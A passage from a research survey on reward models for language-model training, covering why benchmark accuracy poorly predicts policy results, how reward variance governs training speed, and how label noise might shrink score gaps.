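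High scores on several benchmarks don't guarantee a good policy either. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and the preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, which fits the result about lineage, but one pair of judges isn't enough to confirm it.

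Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but misranking two responses that the policy almost never writes may do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless to a policy trained by gradient updates and that others even help it. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, weighting each error by the harm it does usually made accuracy correlate better with the trained policy's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores match best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

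These results suggest a possible explanation for Ivison and colleagues' finding. Their mixed dataset may have made the reward model more accurate on the kinds of pairs in RewardBench but not on the responses the policy later generated.

### Scores that are too close together

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be poor at training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses the policy is likely to write to a prompt. If these scores are nearly equal, the policy gets almost no signal about which responses to make more probable.

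They prove that if V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

V^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. The limit applies to improvement in both the true reward and the reward model's score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't part of the formula. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets most rankings wrong. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the link between variance and speed. In some cases, a policy trained on a proxy did better than one trained on the true reward, because the proxy's scores for different responses were further apart.

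Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might score excellent answers at 1 and terrible ones at −1, and rank ordinary ones correctly but score them all between 0.50 and 0.52. A policy that writes all three kinds would learn quickly from it, but a policy that writes only ordinary answers would learn very slowly. This could be one reason the same reward model suits some policies better than others.

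#### Could label noise slow the policy down?

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores, so they might also slow the policy's training. This is an inference from two separate results, and neither study tested it. At a flip rate of 20%, the gaps between responses with similar scores shrink to about 60% of their original size, and the variance of the scores falls to 36%. Razin and colleagues' formula implies that the minimum training time would then rise by about 41%, even if every ranking stayed correct.

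The effect may be much smaller in practice. Developers commonly rescale a reward model's scores before using them, which cancels any shrinkage that affects all gaps between scores equally. Gao and colleagues expected this to make little difference to their own PPO runs, because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts to the size of the loss. However, smaller gaps still matter when there is a KL penalty. GRPO should cancel a uniform shrinkage too, although Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO.

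Label noise can also increase the variance of a reward model's scores. Coste and colleagues' reward models disagreed much more with flipped labels, so part of the spread in each model's scores must have been error. This variance may make the policy change faster without improving it. A reward model trained on noisy labels could therefore have a variance that looks normal and still improve the policy slowly.

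To separate the effect of shrunken score gaps from that of wrong rankings, one could train two copies of the same policy on a reward model learned from noisy labels. One copy would use the original scores, and the other would use scores rescaled to have the same spread as those of a reward model learned from clean labels. Any improvement from rescaling would be due to correcting the shrunken gaps. If the second copy still did worse than a policy trained on the clean reward model, the difference would come mostly from wrong rankings and from gaps that shrank unevenly, which rescaling can't fix.
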